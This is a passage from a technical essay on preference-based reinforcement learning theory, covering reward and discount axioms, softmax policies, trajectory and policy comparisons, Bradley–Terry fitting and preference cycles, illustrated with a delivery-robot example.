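| From the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, walk one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |
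| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

The model reverses the order of the last two routes because of the reward it gives one step along the high path. Walking one step and then jumping down twice is worth 60, and jumping down twice immediately is worth 70, so the reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. An agent that stays on the high path receives −3 at every step forever, which adds up to −30 after discounting. The reward would have to be 5 for staying there to have its assigned value of 50.

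Changing the fixed discount doesn't help. The same calculation gives (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ) for staying on the high path and (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) for staying on the middle path. For any γ below 1, the middle path's value is exactly 10 higher, when it should be 50 lower.

If each action can have its own discount, both facts about the high path can hold at once. Solving 50 = R + 50γ and 60 = R + 70γ gives γ = 0.5 and R = 25. For a step along the middle path, solving 0 = R + 0·γ and 70 = R + 80γ gives R = 0 and γ = 0.875. Pitis's supplement gives rewards and discounts for the remaining moves and confirms that the example satisfies all seven axioms.

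### The optimizing MDP

The fixed-discount model still gets the best behaviour right, which is to jump down at once. Pitis proves that this is always possible. Let U* be the utility of following an optimal stationary policy, and choose any fixed γ from 0 up to but not including 1. Then define a new reward:

R̂(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ·E[U*(s′)]

Here U*(s,a) is the utility of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. Pitis calls the resulting Markov decision process the "optimizing MDP". It gives the true value of optimal behaviour and of any single action followed by optimal behaviour. For a given γ, only one reward function does both.

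This defends the standard model, but writing down R̂ requires knowing the value of optimal behaviour. If γ = 0, the formula sets the reward equal to U*(s,a), so the reward already contains the solution to the planning problem. The guarantee also doesn't cover the ranking of suboptimal policies.

The two routes in the Cliff Example start on different levels, so the agent never has to choose between them, but the same reversal also occurs between plans that start from the same state. From the high path, the agent could stay there, which is worth 50, or jump to the middle path and stay there, which is worth −2 with the rewards and discounts in Pitis's supplement. The fitted model values these plans at −30 and −20, so an agent that knew only these two would wrongly choose to jump.

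Pitis also derives a formula that relates a policy's loss in the optimizing MDP to its true loss. In the fitted model, staying on the high path is 100 points worse than the best plan from there (−30 against 70), and so is staying on the middle path (−20 against 80). The true losses are 20 and 80, so a policy's loss in the model is an unreliable guide to its true loss. A learner that fits a fixed-discount model to comparisons between mediocre plans may find that no reward function matches all the judge's answers, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

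### Base prospects and the softmax policy

The 2019 theory allows policies to choose actions at random, and it values a 50-50 choice between two actions at the average of their values. Many reinforcement learning methods instead use a softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)). Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. Some of these methods also add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices.

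Suppose that, for the robot at West, the bridge is worth 9.4 and the road 8, with β = 1. The softmax policy takes the bridge about 80 per cent of the time. The average value of its choice is 9.12, but the entropy bonus raises this to 9.62, which makes the policy worth more than always taking the bridge, and independence does not allow that.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) changes what preferences rank to remove the conflict. A base prospect is a starting state with a deterministic plan, which may depend on history, so all the randomness comes from the environment. A lottery over base prospects picks a plan at random before the agent starts. Independence applies to these lotteries but no longer to the agent's own random choices.

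Pitis separates choices from lotteries because chance imposes an outcome, whereas an agent that chooses can still do something else. If the robot learns that the bridge is icy, it can take the road, unless it has to follow the result of a lottery. Pitis therefore allows a choice to be worth more than a lottery with the same probabilities.

Pitis says that the 2019 derivation of reward and discount applies unchanged to base prospects. However, the 2026 paper states dynamic consistency only for deterministic plans, and the cubing example showed that agreement about individual plans is not enough to fix the relation between the two scores. The proof works if dynamic consistency also covers lotteries over deterministic plans. Pitis explicitly makes a further assumption, that the same reward and discount apply when the next state is one where the agent chooses at random.

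Pitis assumes that better actions are more likely in these choices and that improving an action never makes the agent's position worse. He also assumes two versions of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Policy IIA says that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. Write ψ(d) for the ratio when the difference is d. If there are three actions, the ratio of the first to the third is the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. This means that

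ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂)

Since better actions are more likely, the only solutions are exponential functions, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β positive. That gives the softmax policy.

Under Value IIA, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. At West, removing the road would lower the value by 0.22, from 9.62 to 9.40, and the robot takes the road 20 per cent of the time. Any other action whose removal would lower the value by 0.22 must therefore also have a probability of 20 per cent, however many alternatives it has.

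Pitis shows that an action with probability p must then add −(1/β)·log(1 − p) to the value of the choice. The proof builds up a set of actions one at a time and uses the fact that the order can't affect the total. Adding the contributions together gives the value of a state as

V(s) = (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q(s,a))

where the sum is over the available actions. This equals the average value of the agent's choice plus the entropy bonus. Substituting it into the earlier relation between present and future value gives the soft Bellman equation:

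Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ(s,a)·E[V(s′)]

The result depends mainly on Value IIA, as Pitis acknowledges. Without it, we could accept the softmax policy and still value the robot's position at the plain average of 9.12. Pitis offers two alternative assumptions that lead to the same result, but he shows that they are equivalent to Value IIA given the rest of the theory, so they don't provide independent support.

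One reason to doubt the formula is that it counts duplicate options. If the bridge is the only option, West is worth 9.4. Listing the same crossing under ten different names raises the value to about 11.7, although the robot can't do anything new. Pitis discusses a related problem with the probabilities. If a language model has ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good, the softmax policy gives the paraphrases about 91 per cent of the probability. He recommends grouping similar options when this matters. He also concedes that his axioms don't explain why choice is valuable.

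The theorem doesn't establish how to model a human judge either. It is a proposal about how an agent should choose, and it requires at least three actions. With only two actions, as in a pairwise comparison, many other formulas satisfy Policy IIA, so the theorem doesn't single out the Bradley–Terry model.

### Asking people about prospects

Both versions of the theory require someone to rank prospects, and Pitis concedes that there is "no obvious way" for people to express such preferences. The task is usually harder than in the delivery robot example, where one sentence describes the plan. An agent with 20 states and 4 actions in each has about a trillion deterministic stationary policies, and a neural network's policy may have no short description. A judge would also need to know how the environment responds.

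Pitis suggests some easier questions. People might rank broad goals, leaving a separate reward function to guide the agent towards the goal it selects. They might also find it easier to judge how much an agent's behaviour affects its long-run visits to different states than to name a discount for each action. Both are untested ideas for further work.

A more direct reply is to let the agent demonstrate the plan. We run the policy several times from the starting state and show the judge recordings of these runs, which are called roll-outs. Fürnkranz and colleagues have used roll-outs to compare actions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the approach some theoretical support. It assumes that preferences between policies depend only on the probabilities of the histories that the policies produce. If that is right, a large enough set of recordings contains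 everything that matters about a plan, and the judge never has to read the policy.

One recording of each plan is not enough to compare them reliably. Taking the bridge from West and pushing on in the marsh is worse on average than taking the road. But nine times out of ten the bridge recording shows a direct arrival worth 10, so the judge will usually prefer the worse plan. A judge who sees ten recordings of the bridge plan still has a 35 per cent chance of never seeing the marsh. The judge needs 29 recordings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and about 3,000 if the plan leads to the marsh only once in a thousand runs.

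If the judge scores each recording separately and we average the scores, we assume independence over trajectories, which Pitis doubts. A judge whose preferences satisfy independence could have ranked trajectories from the start. The mother with one treat has preferences that violate it. A single recording shows one child getting the treat, and her preference for the coin toss appears only when she considers the possible outcomes together. She would have to compare whole batches of recordings, which is closer to ranking prospects but much harder for her than comparing two clips.

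Roll-outs also require carrying out the plan. This may be easy in a simulator, but testing whether a real robot should push on through the marsh could mean losing several robots. And the learner keeps changing its policy, so by the time the judge has watched enough recordings, the agent may no longer follow the plan shown in them.

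## Trajectories: ranking what happened

Most preference-based learners ask people to compare trajectories or segments, because people can watch recordings of them. Ranking trajectories can also be defended on theoretical grounds.

### What each kind of question asks of the judge

Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback by what the expert compares. Each kind divides the work differently between the expert and the algorithm.

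| The expert compares | What she has to do | What the algorithm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions in one state | Foresee the long-term result of each action | Pick the preferred action, and generalise to other states |
| Two states | Estimate how things will go from each state | Work out which actions lead to the preferred states |
| Two trajectories | Evaluate two finished runs | Work out which states or actions made one run better |

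They consider trajectories "arguably the least demanding" for the expert, because she can evaluate results directly. She can see that one robot arm moves jerkily and another moves straight to its goal, without having to predict anything.

Watching two long videos still takes time. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that states can be easy to compare, since a judge of a video game may need only a single frame. This works when the frame shows what matters, such as a robot lying on its side. A frame of a robot entering the marsh is also quick to view, but the judge has to guess what the robot will do next.

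Wirth and colleagues also call trajectories the most general kind of feedback, because one can rewrite the other kinds as comparisons of very short trajectories. Preferring the bridge to the road at West becomes preferring the one-step trajectory (West, bridge) to (West, road). Preferring one state to another becomes a set of such comparisons, where the best action in the preferred state is preferred to every action in the other state.

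The rewriting is formally correct, but it can change what an answer means. In the delivery example, both first steps earn a reward of 0. A judge who prefers the bridge does so because of what follows, which is worth 9.4 for the bridge and 8 for the road. If a learner treats her answers like any other comparison of runs, it will assign the first step over the bridge 1.4 points more than the first step along the road. Adding those points to the later results raises the value of "take the bridge, then push on" from 7 to 8.4, which puts this plan above the road. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) likewise describes comparisons at a state and comparisons of trajectories as "not directly reducible to each other". It studies a setting where the learner shows the judge a pair of actions in each state, and the pair can affect which state comes next.

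### From comparisons to a policy

An algorithm can use the answers to adjust a policy directly, to predict which action the expert would prefer in each state, or to learn a numerical score for trajectories. Wirth and colleagues point out that a score lets the algorithm evaluate new trajectories without asking the expert again, although errors in the score can mislead the algorithm.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the scoring approach with deep neural networks. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot locomotion without access to the reward function, from feedback on about 0.1 per cent of their interactions with the environment. They needed so little feedback because the method separates learning the goal from learning how to achieve it. Once the learner has an estimated reward function, it can practise on its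 own.

Suppose the reward network gives a bridge delivery and a road delivery 9 points each, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split. If the judge picks the bridge run, fitting raises that run's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite answer, here 0.5. Once the bridge run leads by 2 points, the model gives the road run a probability of only 0.12, so another vote for the bridge changes the scores little, while a vote for the road changes them a lot. If 88 out of 100 answers favour the bridge, the gap settles at log(88/12), or about 2 points.

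Wirth and colleagues report that every method in their survey that learns step rewards from trajectories sums those rewards without a discount, so that the expert doesn't have to consider how later rewards shrink. The sum stays finite because each trajectory has a finite number of steps. The reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy can still use a discount.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) observes that most current methods closely follow the 2017 framework and add only ways to ask fewer questions or to train the policy better. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same summed rewards and Bradley–Terry model, with a third answer for indifference. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that processes images and text replaces the human judge of a simulated robotic arm. The system updates the reward function and the policy in turn, and can also learn from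 rankings of more than two clips. Exceptions include *SP3O* (2026), which trains a policy on segment comparisons without a reward model.

Separating the goal from behaviour also helps in theoretical work. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. When its algorithm switches from numerical scores to comparisons, it fits the reward differently but trains the policy the same way.

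### Which step earned the preference

When a judge prefers one run to another, the learner doesn't find out which step made the difference. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Suppose the learner stores a number for each kind of step and scores a run by adding up the numbers for its steps. Each answer from the judge then raises the number for every step in the preferred run and lowers it for every step in the other run, all by the same amount. A step that appears once in each run keeps the same number. The learner can separate the effects of the steps only by seeing them in other combinations.

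Sometimes the available runs don't contain the right combinations. Here are two reward functions for the delivery robot.

| Step | Mostly rewards results | Mostly rewards setting off |
|---|---|---|
| Set off over the bridge | 0 | 10 |
| Set off along the road | −2 | 8 |
| Arrive | 10 | 0 |
| Call for help in the marsh | 4 | −6 |
| Push on in the marsh | −20 | −30 |

Both functions give the four complete runs their correct scores of 10, 8, 4 and −20, so no number of comparisons between those runs can distinguish the functions. But suppose the robot can also turn back halfway across the bridge without penalty. Under the function that rewards setting off, it earns 10 points each time it starts across, so it does best by going back and forth forever without delivering the parcel. A judge who saw recordings of this would reject it, which is a good reason to keep asking the judge questions as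 the policy changes.

Some algorithms avoid the problem by scoring the run as a whole. Wirth and colleagues describe methods that divide the states into clusters and score a run by the share of time it spends in each. Other methods ask for comparisons of states and leave the expert to work out the long-term consequences. In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz tried crediting only the actions taken in states that both runs visited. They then reduced the number of comparisons further by assuming that every step contributes equally to the result, but the survey notes that many tasks violate this assumption. In the delivery example, one step in the marsh can lose 24 points more than the alternative.

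Step rewards remain popular because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use them. They can also transfer to a new environment, since they don't depend on how likely each next state is. But using them requires assuming that the judge's evaluation of each step depends only on the state and action that the learner records. If she sees that the parcel is crushed but the robot's sensors can't detect it, the learner will attribute her complaint to something else.

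### Runs that start in different places

Credit assignment is harder when two runs start in different states, because the judge may prefer one run for its starting state or for what the agent did there. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such preferences. Yet their survey includes the method of Christiano and colleagues, who didn't assume they could reset the environment and so generally compared segments that began in different states. *UBP2* (2026) samples segments uniformly from whole trajectories, so its segments can also start in different states.

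The two positions are compatible. A model that sums step rewards can process any pair of clips, but using it means assuming that the judge compares the sums. Suppose one clip starts in the marsh and ends with a rescue, worth 4, and the other starts at West and ends with a road delivery, worth 8. A judge who looks at results prefers the delivery, and the learner correctly scores deliveries above rescues. One who looks at skill might prefer the rescue, because the robot in the marsh did the best it could, while the robot at West gave up 1.4 points by not taking the bridge. Regret-based models of raters describe this kind of answer. The learner would then score rescues above deliveries and might steer the robot into the marsh.

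Starting both runs in the same state removes this ambiguity and may lose less information than one would expect. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if utilities add up along a run, preferences over lotteries of runs from one starting state determine all preferences over lotteries of runs from any state reachable from there. The value of a later stretch is the value of the whole run minus the value of the part before it. For instance, if reaching the marsh from West is worth 0 and reaching it and then calling for help is worth 4, calling for help from the marsh is worth 4. The method requires comparisons that include unfinished runs. It also gives no information about East, which the robot can't reach from West.

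For language models, the starting state is the prompt, and the actions are the pieces of text the model adds. The trajectories being compared usually share a starting state because the judge compares two answers to the same prompt. In a single answer without outside tools, the only randomness is in the model's choice of words, so neither answer can turn out better through luck in the environment.

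*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that theory doesn't require comparing answers to the same prompt, and that comparing across prompts can produce more accurate labels because answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so the better one is easier to identify. Suppose the answers to one prompt are worth 1 and 2, and the answers to another are worth 6 and 7. A Bradley–Terry judge picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time within a prompt and at least 98 per cent of the time across prompts. But the model has to answer whatever prompt it is given, so it needs to learn the 1-point difference between answers to the same prompt, and the easier comparisons mostly reflect the difference between the prompts.

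### From single runs to lotteries

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, like Bowling and colleagues, base the axiomatic defence of trajectories on preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite runs. A ranking of single runs would not be enough. Taking the bridge from West and pushing on in the marsh is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of a direct delivery and a 0.1 chance of the loss valued at −20. The possible loss therefore counts against the plan, but this approach doesn't accommodate a judge who rates the successful run itself lower because of what could have happened.

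Comparisons of single runs are a poor substitute for comparisons of lotteries. The Bradley–Terry model gets its scale from how often the judge's answers vary, and they hardly vary when one option is much worse. If the loss in the marsh were worth −2 instead of −20, a Bradley–Terry judge would still prefer a rescue to a loss 99.75 per cent of the time, so a hundred answers would probably look the same in both cases. Yet the plan to push on would be worth 8.8 with a loss of −2 and 7 with a loss of −20, and that difference determines whether it beats the road. A more direct test is to ask whether she would accept a one-in-ten chance of the loss to get the bridge delivery. This also avoids assuming that her errors follow the same scale as her attitude to risk.

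If preferences over these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, each run h has a utility u(h). Bowling and colleagues observe that this already provides a reward for every step. The reward for a transition t after a history h is the change in utility that the transition causes:

r(t;h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When we add these rewards along a run, everything cancels except the final utility and the utility of the empty history, which we can set to 0. In this trivial sense, maximising expected utility always means maximising an expected sum of rewards.

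But the reward may depend on the whole history. The company from earlier loses a contract if its robot calls for help a third time in one week. Suppose a week with one rescue has a utility of 4, a week with two has 8, and a week with three has −40. Calling for help then earns 4 on each of the first two occasions and −48 on the third, although the robot takes the same action in the same marsh. In general, an agent would have to remember its entire past to compute its reward, and a learner would need a separate number for every possible run. With ten kinds of transition that can occur in any order, there are 100,000 different runs of length five.

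### Forgetting the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reduce these numbers with a condition called memorylessness. Write τ·L for a run τ followed by a lottery L over what comes next. For any τ that ends in state s and any lotteries L and M that start from s,

τ·L is at least as good as τ·M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

In other words, the judge can ignore how the agent reached s when she ranks what might happen next. The company with the contract violates the condition unless the state records the number of rescues. (Pitis's dynamic consistency compares plans before and after an action, whereas memorylessness compares lotteries over runs.)

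The rest follows from the uniqueness of utility, as in Pitis's derivation. Putting a transition t in front of every continuation preserves their ranking, so it can change only the zero point and unit of their utilities. If we give the empty run a utility of 0, then

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ)

where m(t) is positive. Each transition needs only these two numbers, a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. In the example with ten transitions, 20 numbers replace 100,000. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a decision process with such rewards an affine-reward MDP. They show that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided every policy has a well-defined value.

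The multiplier can be greater than 1. Suppose the robot can load one parcel, with a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, or five parcels, with a reward of −1 for the extra time and a multiplier of 5.

| Parcels loaded | Bridge delivery | Road delivery |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 + 1 × 10 = 10 | 0 + 1 × 8 = 8 |
| Five | −1 + 5 × 10 = 49 | −1 + 5 × 8 = 39 |

The bridge delivery beats the road delivery whatever the robot has loaded, so memorylessness holds. However, no ordinary sum of step rewards fits the table, because the bridge would have to add 2 points with one parcel and 10 with five. The standard pipeline, which sums rewards without multipliers, would need a state that records the number of parcels.

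The plain sum requires a stronger condition, additivity. Under additivity, we can swap the openings of equally probable runs in a lottery without changing the judge's ranking, and a better opening followed by a better continuation always makes a better run. The parcels break this rule. Loading five is worse than loading one if nothing follows (−1 against 0), and the road is worse than the bridge, but five parcels by road are worth 39 and one by bridge only 10. So learners that fit undiscounted sums to comparisons assume that the judge's preferences are additive, as well as that she can ignore the past.

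Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider judges who care only about where a run starts and ends. The utility of a run is then φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ, at least when one state can lead to all the others. They suggest that chess and freestyle swimming fit this description, but gymnastics and diving don't, because the way an athlete performs matters in those sports.

### Temporal γ-indifference

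Bowling and colleagues use histories of observations and actions, so they don't have to assume that the agent sees a complete state. Their extra condition compares delays. For any transition t there must be a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for any lotteries A and B over histories the judge is indifferent between these two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

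This condition, temporal γ-indifference, is stated in terms of gambles and means that putting t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t).

For a numerical example, let t be an hour's wait at the depot, with a reward of −1 and γ(t) = 0.5. Let A be a bridge delivery, worth 10, and B a rescue, worth 4. Waiting for A is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and waiting for B is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so the gambles are worth the same:

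- Wait for the delivery, or get the rescue at once: 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 4
- Wait for the rescue, or get the delivery at once: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4

If γ(t) is 1, each gamble becomes a fair coin toss, and the judge doesn't mind which of the two results comes after the wait. She may dislike waiting, but the probability that she has to wait is the same in both gambles.

With only two continuations, one can often choose a γ that makes the condition hold, so a third gives a stronger test. A road delivery is worth 8, so with the same γ, waiting and then delivering by road must be worth −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3. Suppose the judge values that sequence at 3.5 instead. Without the wait, she considers the road delivery exactly as good as a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the bridge delivery and a 1/3 chance of the rescue. After the wait, she prefers the road delivery, since waiting for the lottery is worth only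 3. The wait has changed how she ranks the continuations, so she also violates memorylessness.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and temporal γ-indifference if and only if we can write

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

with a reward that depends only on the latest transition. They call this the Markov reward theorem. The judge's preferences determine the discount as well as the reward. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounted reward, while γ = 1 throughout gives a plain sum and is equivalent to additivity. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the condition to require one fixed discount for all transitions.

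They also state that allowing γ(t) to be any non-negative number makes their condition equivalent to memorylessness. This is not quite right when γ(t) is 0, because every continuation after t is then equally good, whereas the original form of memorylessness requires t to preserve the ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* restates memorylessness to allow "terminal" events after which nothing matters, which removes the discrepancy. Allowing multipliers above 1 does make a difference, since the five parcels need a multiplier of 5 and Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows at most 1.

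The theorem also shows which goals a reward function can't express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that these include goals whose parts we can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. A simpler example is someone who wants the robot to alternate between its two routes. She prefers the bridge after a road trip and the road after a bridge trip, so a reward that depends only on the latest trip can't express her preference. Adding the previous route to the state solves that problem, but a larger state doesn't help when someone can't compare the parts of a goal, such as justice and mercy.

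### Goals before environments

Bowling and colleagues have a philosophical reason for ranking histories instead of policies. They want a goal to come before any facts about the environment, so that the agent has to use its intelligence to discover how to achieve it. If the goal already specifies the right behaviour, the agent only has to carry it out.

The delivery example shows the practical advantage. Let q be the probability that the bridge leads to the marsh. The plan to take the bridge and call for help is worth 10(1 − q) + 4q, or 10 − 6q, which is more than the road's 8 only if q is less than 1/3. At West, q is 0.1. If a flood raises it to 0.4, the plan is worth 7.6 and the road is better. A company that had ranked the two plans would have to rank them again, while one that had ranked lotteries over the four results would only need to tell the robot about the flood, or let it find out.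 The second company could have stated its preferences before anyone had surveyed the bridge.

The agent and the judge can observe different things. In a second version of the theorem, the histories consist of what the designer observes, which may include more than the agent sees, and the designer sends the agent a reward based on those observations. For the robot with the crushed parcel, somebody who can see the damage has to supply the reward, because the robot can't compute it.

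A ranking of histories also covers impossible runs. Pitis complained about this, but it is useful before anyone knows the environment. A more serious limit is that a judge can rank runs without knowing the environment only if her preferences are about runs. Someone who objects to the bridge because it is a reckless choice needs to know q before she can evaluate even a successful crossing.

### Priorities that allow no trade

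Some people want safety to come before everything else. One common way to formalise this is a constrained decision process, in which the agent maximises one expected reward while keeping another at or above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence. In a simplified version of their example, a fast run scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, while a slow run scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. The average safety score must not fall below 0.

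| Lottery | Average speed | Average safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast or slow, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: fast for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| A or a slow run, with equal chances | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B or a slow run, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But if we mix each equally with a slow run, both mixtures stay within the limit, and the one containing B is better because it is faster. This reversal violates independence.

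*Beyond Scalar Rewards* keeps independence and gives up continuity, so it uses Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem to compare lists of numbers instead of single utilities. Under a condition called Safety First, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Two numbers per outcome are then enough. A safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility), and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The judge first compares the lotteries' probabilities of staying safe and considers ordinary utility only if those are equal.

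Suppose the unsafe outcome is losing the robot by pushing on through the marsh. From West, the plan to take the bridge and call for help has a utility of (0, 9.4), and the road has (0, 8). The plan to push on has a 0.9 chance of (0, 10) and a 0.1 chance of (−1, 0), which averages to (−0.1, 9). Pushing on would remain the worst of the three even if a direct delivery were worth a million.

Under memorylessness, the formula for a run stays the same, except that the reward becomes a list and the multiplier becomes a matrix. When the list has two entries, the matrix makes a step's ordinary reward count only in the branches that stay safe. If loading the robot has a reward of −1 and leaves the future undiscounted, the plan to push on changes from (−0.1, 9) to (−0.1, 8.1), because the −1 counts with probability 0.9.

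*Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that in finite problems where future rewards are discounted at every step, some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. In constrained problems, by contrast, the agent may have to randomise, and the best memoryless policy can change with the distribution of starting states.

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a judge with finite scores. It predicts that she will sometimes choose the unsafe run, and if she never does, fitting keeps lowering that run's score without limit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that strict priority suits only objectives that people refuse to trade against each other, which may be uncommon. If the road carries a one-in-a-billion risk and the bridge a two-in-a-billion risk, the robot must take the road however slow it is. Exact ties between real risks are rare, so the second entry would seldom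 decide anything.

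## Policies: ranking rules of behaviour

A company ultimately installs a policy on its robot. A recording shows only one of the outcomes that a policy can lead to, but the company has to accept all of them, which is a reason to compare policies directly.

Some aims also concern behaviour as a whole. Suppose the company wants its robot to be predictable, so that staff know where to look for it. The robot should use the same route from West and from East, and either route will do. Each run starts from only one depot, so no single recording can show whether the robot meets this aim. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the similar example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, but may move in any direction it likes as long as it never changes. The paper also argues that naming a goal or a best policy isn't enough, because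 it doesn't rank the failures. An agent that should reach a flag may instead stay still or walk into a fire, and most people would consider the fire worse.

### Comparing policies through their runs

Researchers have mostly compared policies through roll-outs. Wirth and colleagues describe several methods of this kind.

Pitis lists Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's 2011 method under preferences over policies. The judge compares runs, although the purpose is to choose a policy. The method describes each run by numerical features and learns a weight for each feature, which it uses to score the runs. It penalises the weights when the preferred run leads by less than one point, and the penalty grows as the lead shrinks.

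Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's method of 2012 assigns a probability to every policy in a family. The learner draws a starting state and two policies, runs both policies from that state, and may show the judge the resulting pair of runs. It then raises the probability of policies whose own runs resemble the run she preferred more than the one she rejected. Under a given policy, the probability of her answer is

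Φ((average distance to the rejected run − average distance to the preferred run) / (√2·σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the judge's noise. If a policy's runs lie at an average distance of 1 from the preferred run and 3 from the rejected one, and σ is 1, her answer has a probability of 92 per cent. The weak point is the distance. A robot sinking in the marsh may be a few metres from one waiting there for help, yet their results differ by 24 points.

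Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2013, 2014) needed no distance because they compared policies by win rate:

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) = E[ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂)]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are runs of the two policies, and ρ is the probability that the judge prefers the first run. The learner estimates the win rate as the share of comparisons that π₁'s runs win. It uses confidence bounds to decide which policies to compare next, and an evolutionary search to propose new ones. It returns the policy with the highest total win rate against the others. The method needs many comparisons because the results for one pair of policies don't carry over to another pair.

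### Where the runs start

Wilson's and Busa-Fekete's methods draw the starting state from a fixed distribution and run both policies from that state. As with average returns, fixing the distribution restores asymmetry, because each pair of policies then has one win rate and the two policies cannot both win more than half the time.

But the ranking still depends on the distribution of starting states. By average return, "bridge, then help" beat the road only if the probability w of starting at West was above 5/12.

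Win rates give a different threshold. A judge who always picks the better result prefers the bridge run 90 per cent of the time from West and 50 per cent from East, so the bridge plan wins overall for any w above 0. With a Bradley–Terry judge, it wins when w is above about 0.15. So if three runs in ten start at West, the road has the higher average return (8 against 7.72), but the bridge has the higher win rate.

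*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) averages a language model's win rate over a distribution of prompts. A model that answers medical questions well and legal questions badly may therefore rise or fall in the ranking as the mix of questions changes.

### Winning often and winning by a lot

The two thresholds differ because a win rate depends on how often a policy wins, not on the margin. Suppose nobody answers the robot's calls, so in the marsh it can only push on. The bridge is then the worse choice from West, yet its run still wins 90 per cent of the comparisons, or 79 per cent with a Bradley–Terry judge. It would win just as often if losing the robot were worth −2,000. Watching more recordings would only make the estimate of the win rate more precise.

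Munos and colleagues construct a case with three answers, scored 0, 2.20 and 0.69, where the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A policy that can give any answer should always give the second, whether policies are ranked by average score or by how often they win. But if a policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second, the best average score is 0.73, from mixing those two and never giving the third. Always giving the third scores only 0.69, but it beats the mixture 50.5 per cent of the time. The robot faces a similar constraint, because it can't take the direct crossing without risking the marsh.

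### Policies that beat one another in a circle

Win rates can also fail to produce a ranking. In an example that Munos and colleagues adapt from a classic dice puzzle, each policy has three equally likely returns.

| Policy | Possible returns | Average return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Beats B with probability 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | Beats C with probability 5/9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | Beats A with probability 5/9 |

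A wins five of the nine equally likely pairings of its runs with B's, because its 9 beats all three of B's returns and its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1. The other two counts work out the same way.

The judge in this example is consistent, since every run has a definite score and she always prefers the higher one. Asymmetry holds between the policies too, because A beats B 5/9 of the time and B beats A only 4/9 of the time. Negative transitivity fails because A isn't preferred to C, and C isn't preferred to B, but A is preferred to B. No assignment of scores to the three policies can reproduce this pattern. Ranking the policies by average return avoids the cycle because all three tie, but it requires a scale as well as an order. Replacing A's 9 with 900 would raise its average to 302 and leave every win rate unchanged.

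The same numbers can produce a cycle when people disagree. Suppose three raters score answers A, B and C. The first gives them 2, 1 and 3, the second 4, 6 and 5, and the third 9, 8 and 7. Each rater has a consistent ranking, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also show that if there are at least three raters and their rankings are modelled as random draws, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This probability overstates the practical problem, because a cycle among three answers that nobody would choose counts as much as one among the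 best answers, and real raters may agree more than random draws do.

### A policy that no other beats

If policies can form a cycle, there may be no policy that beats all the others. Munos and colleagues therefore look for one that no other policy beats more than half the time:

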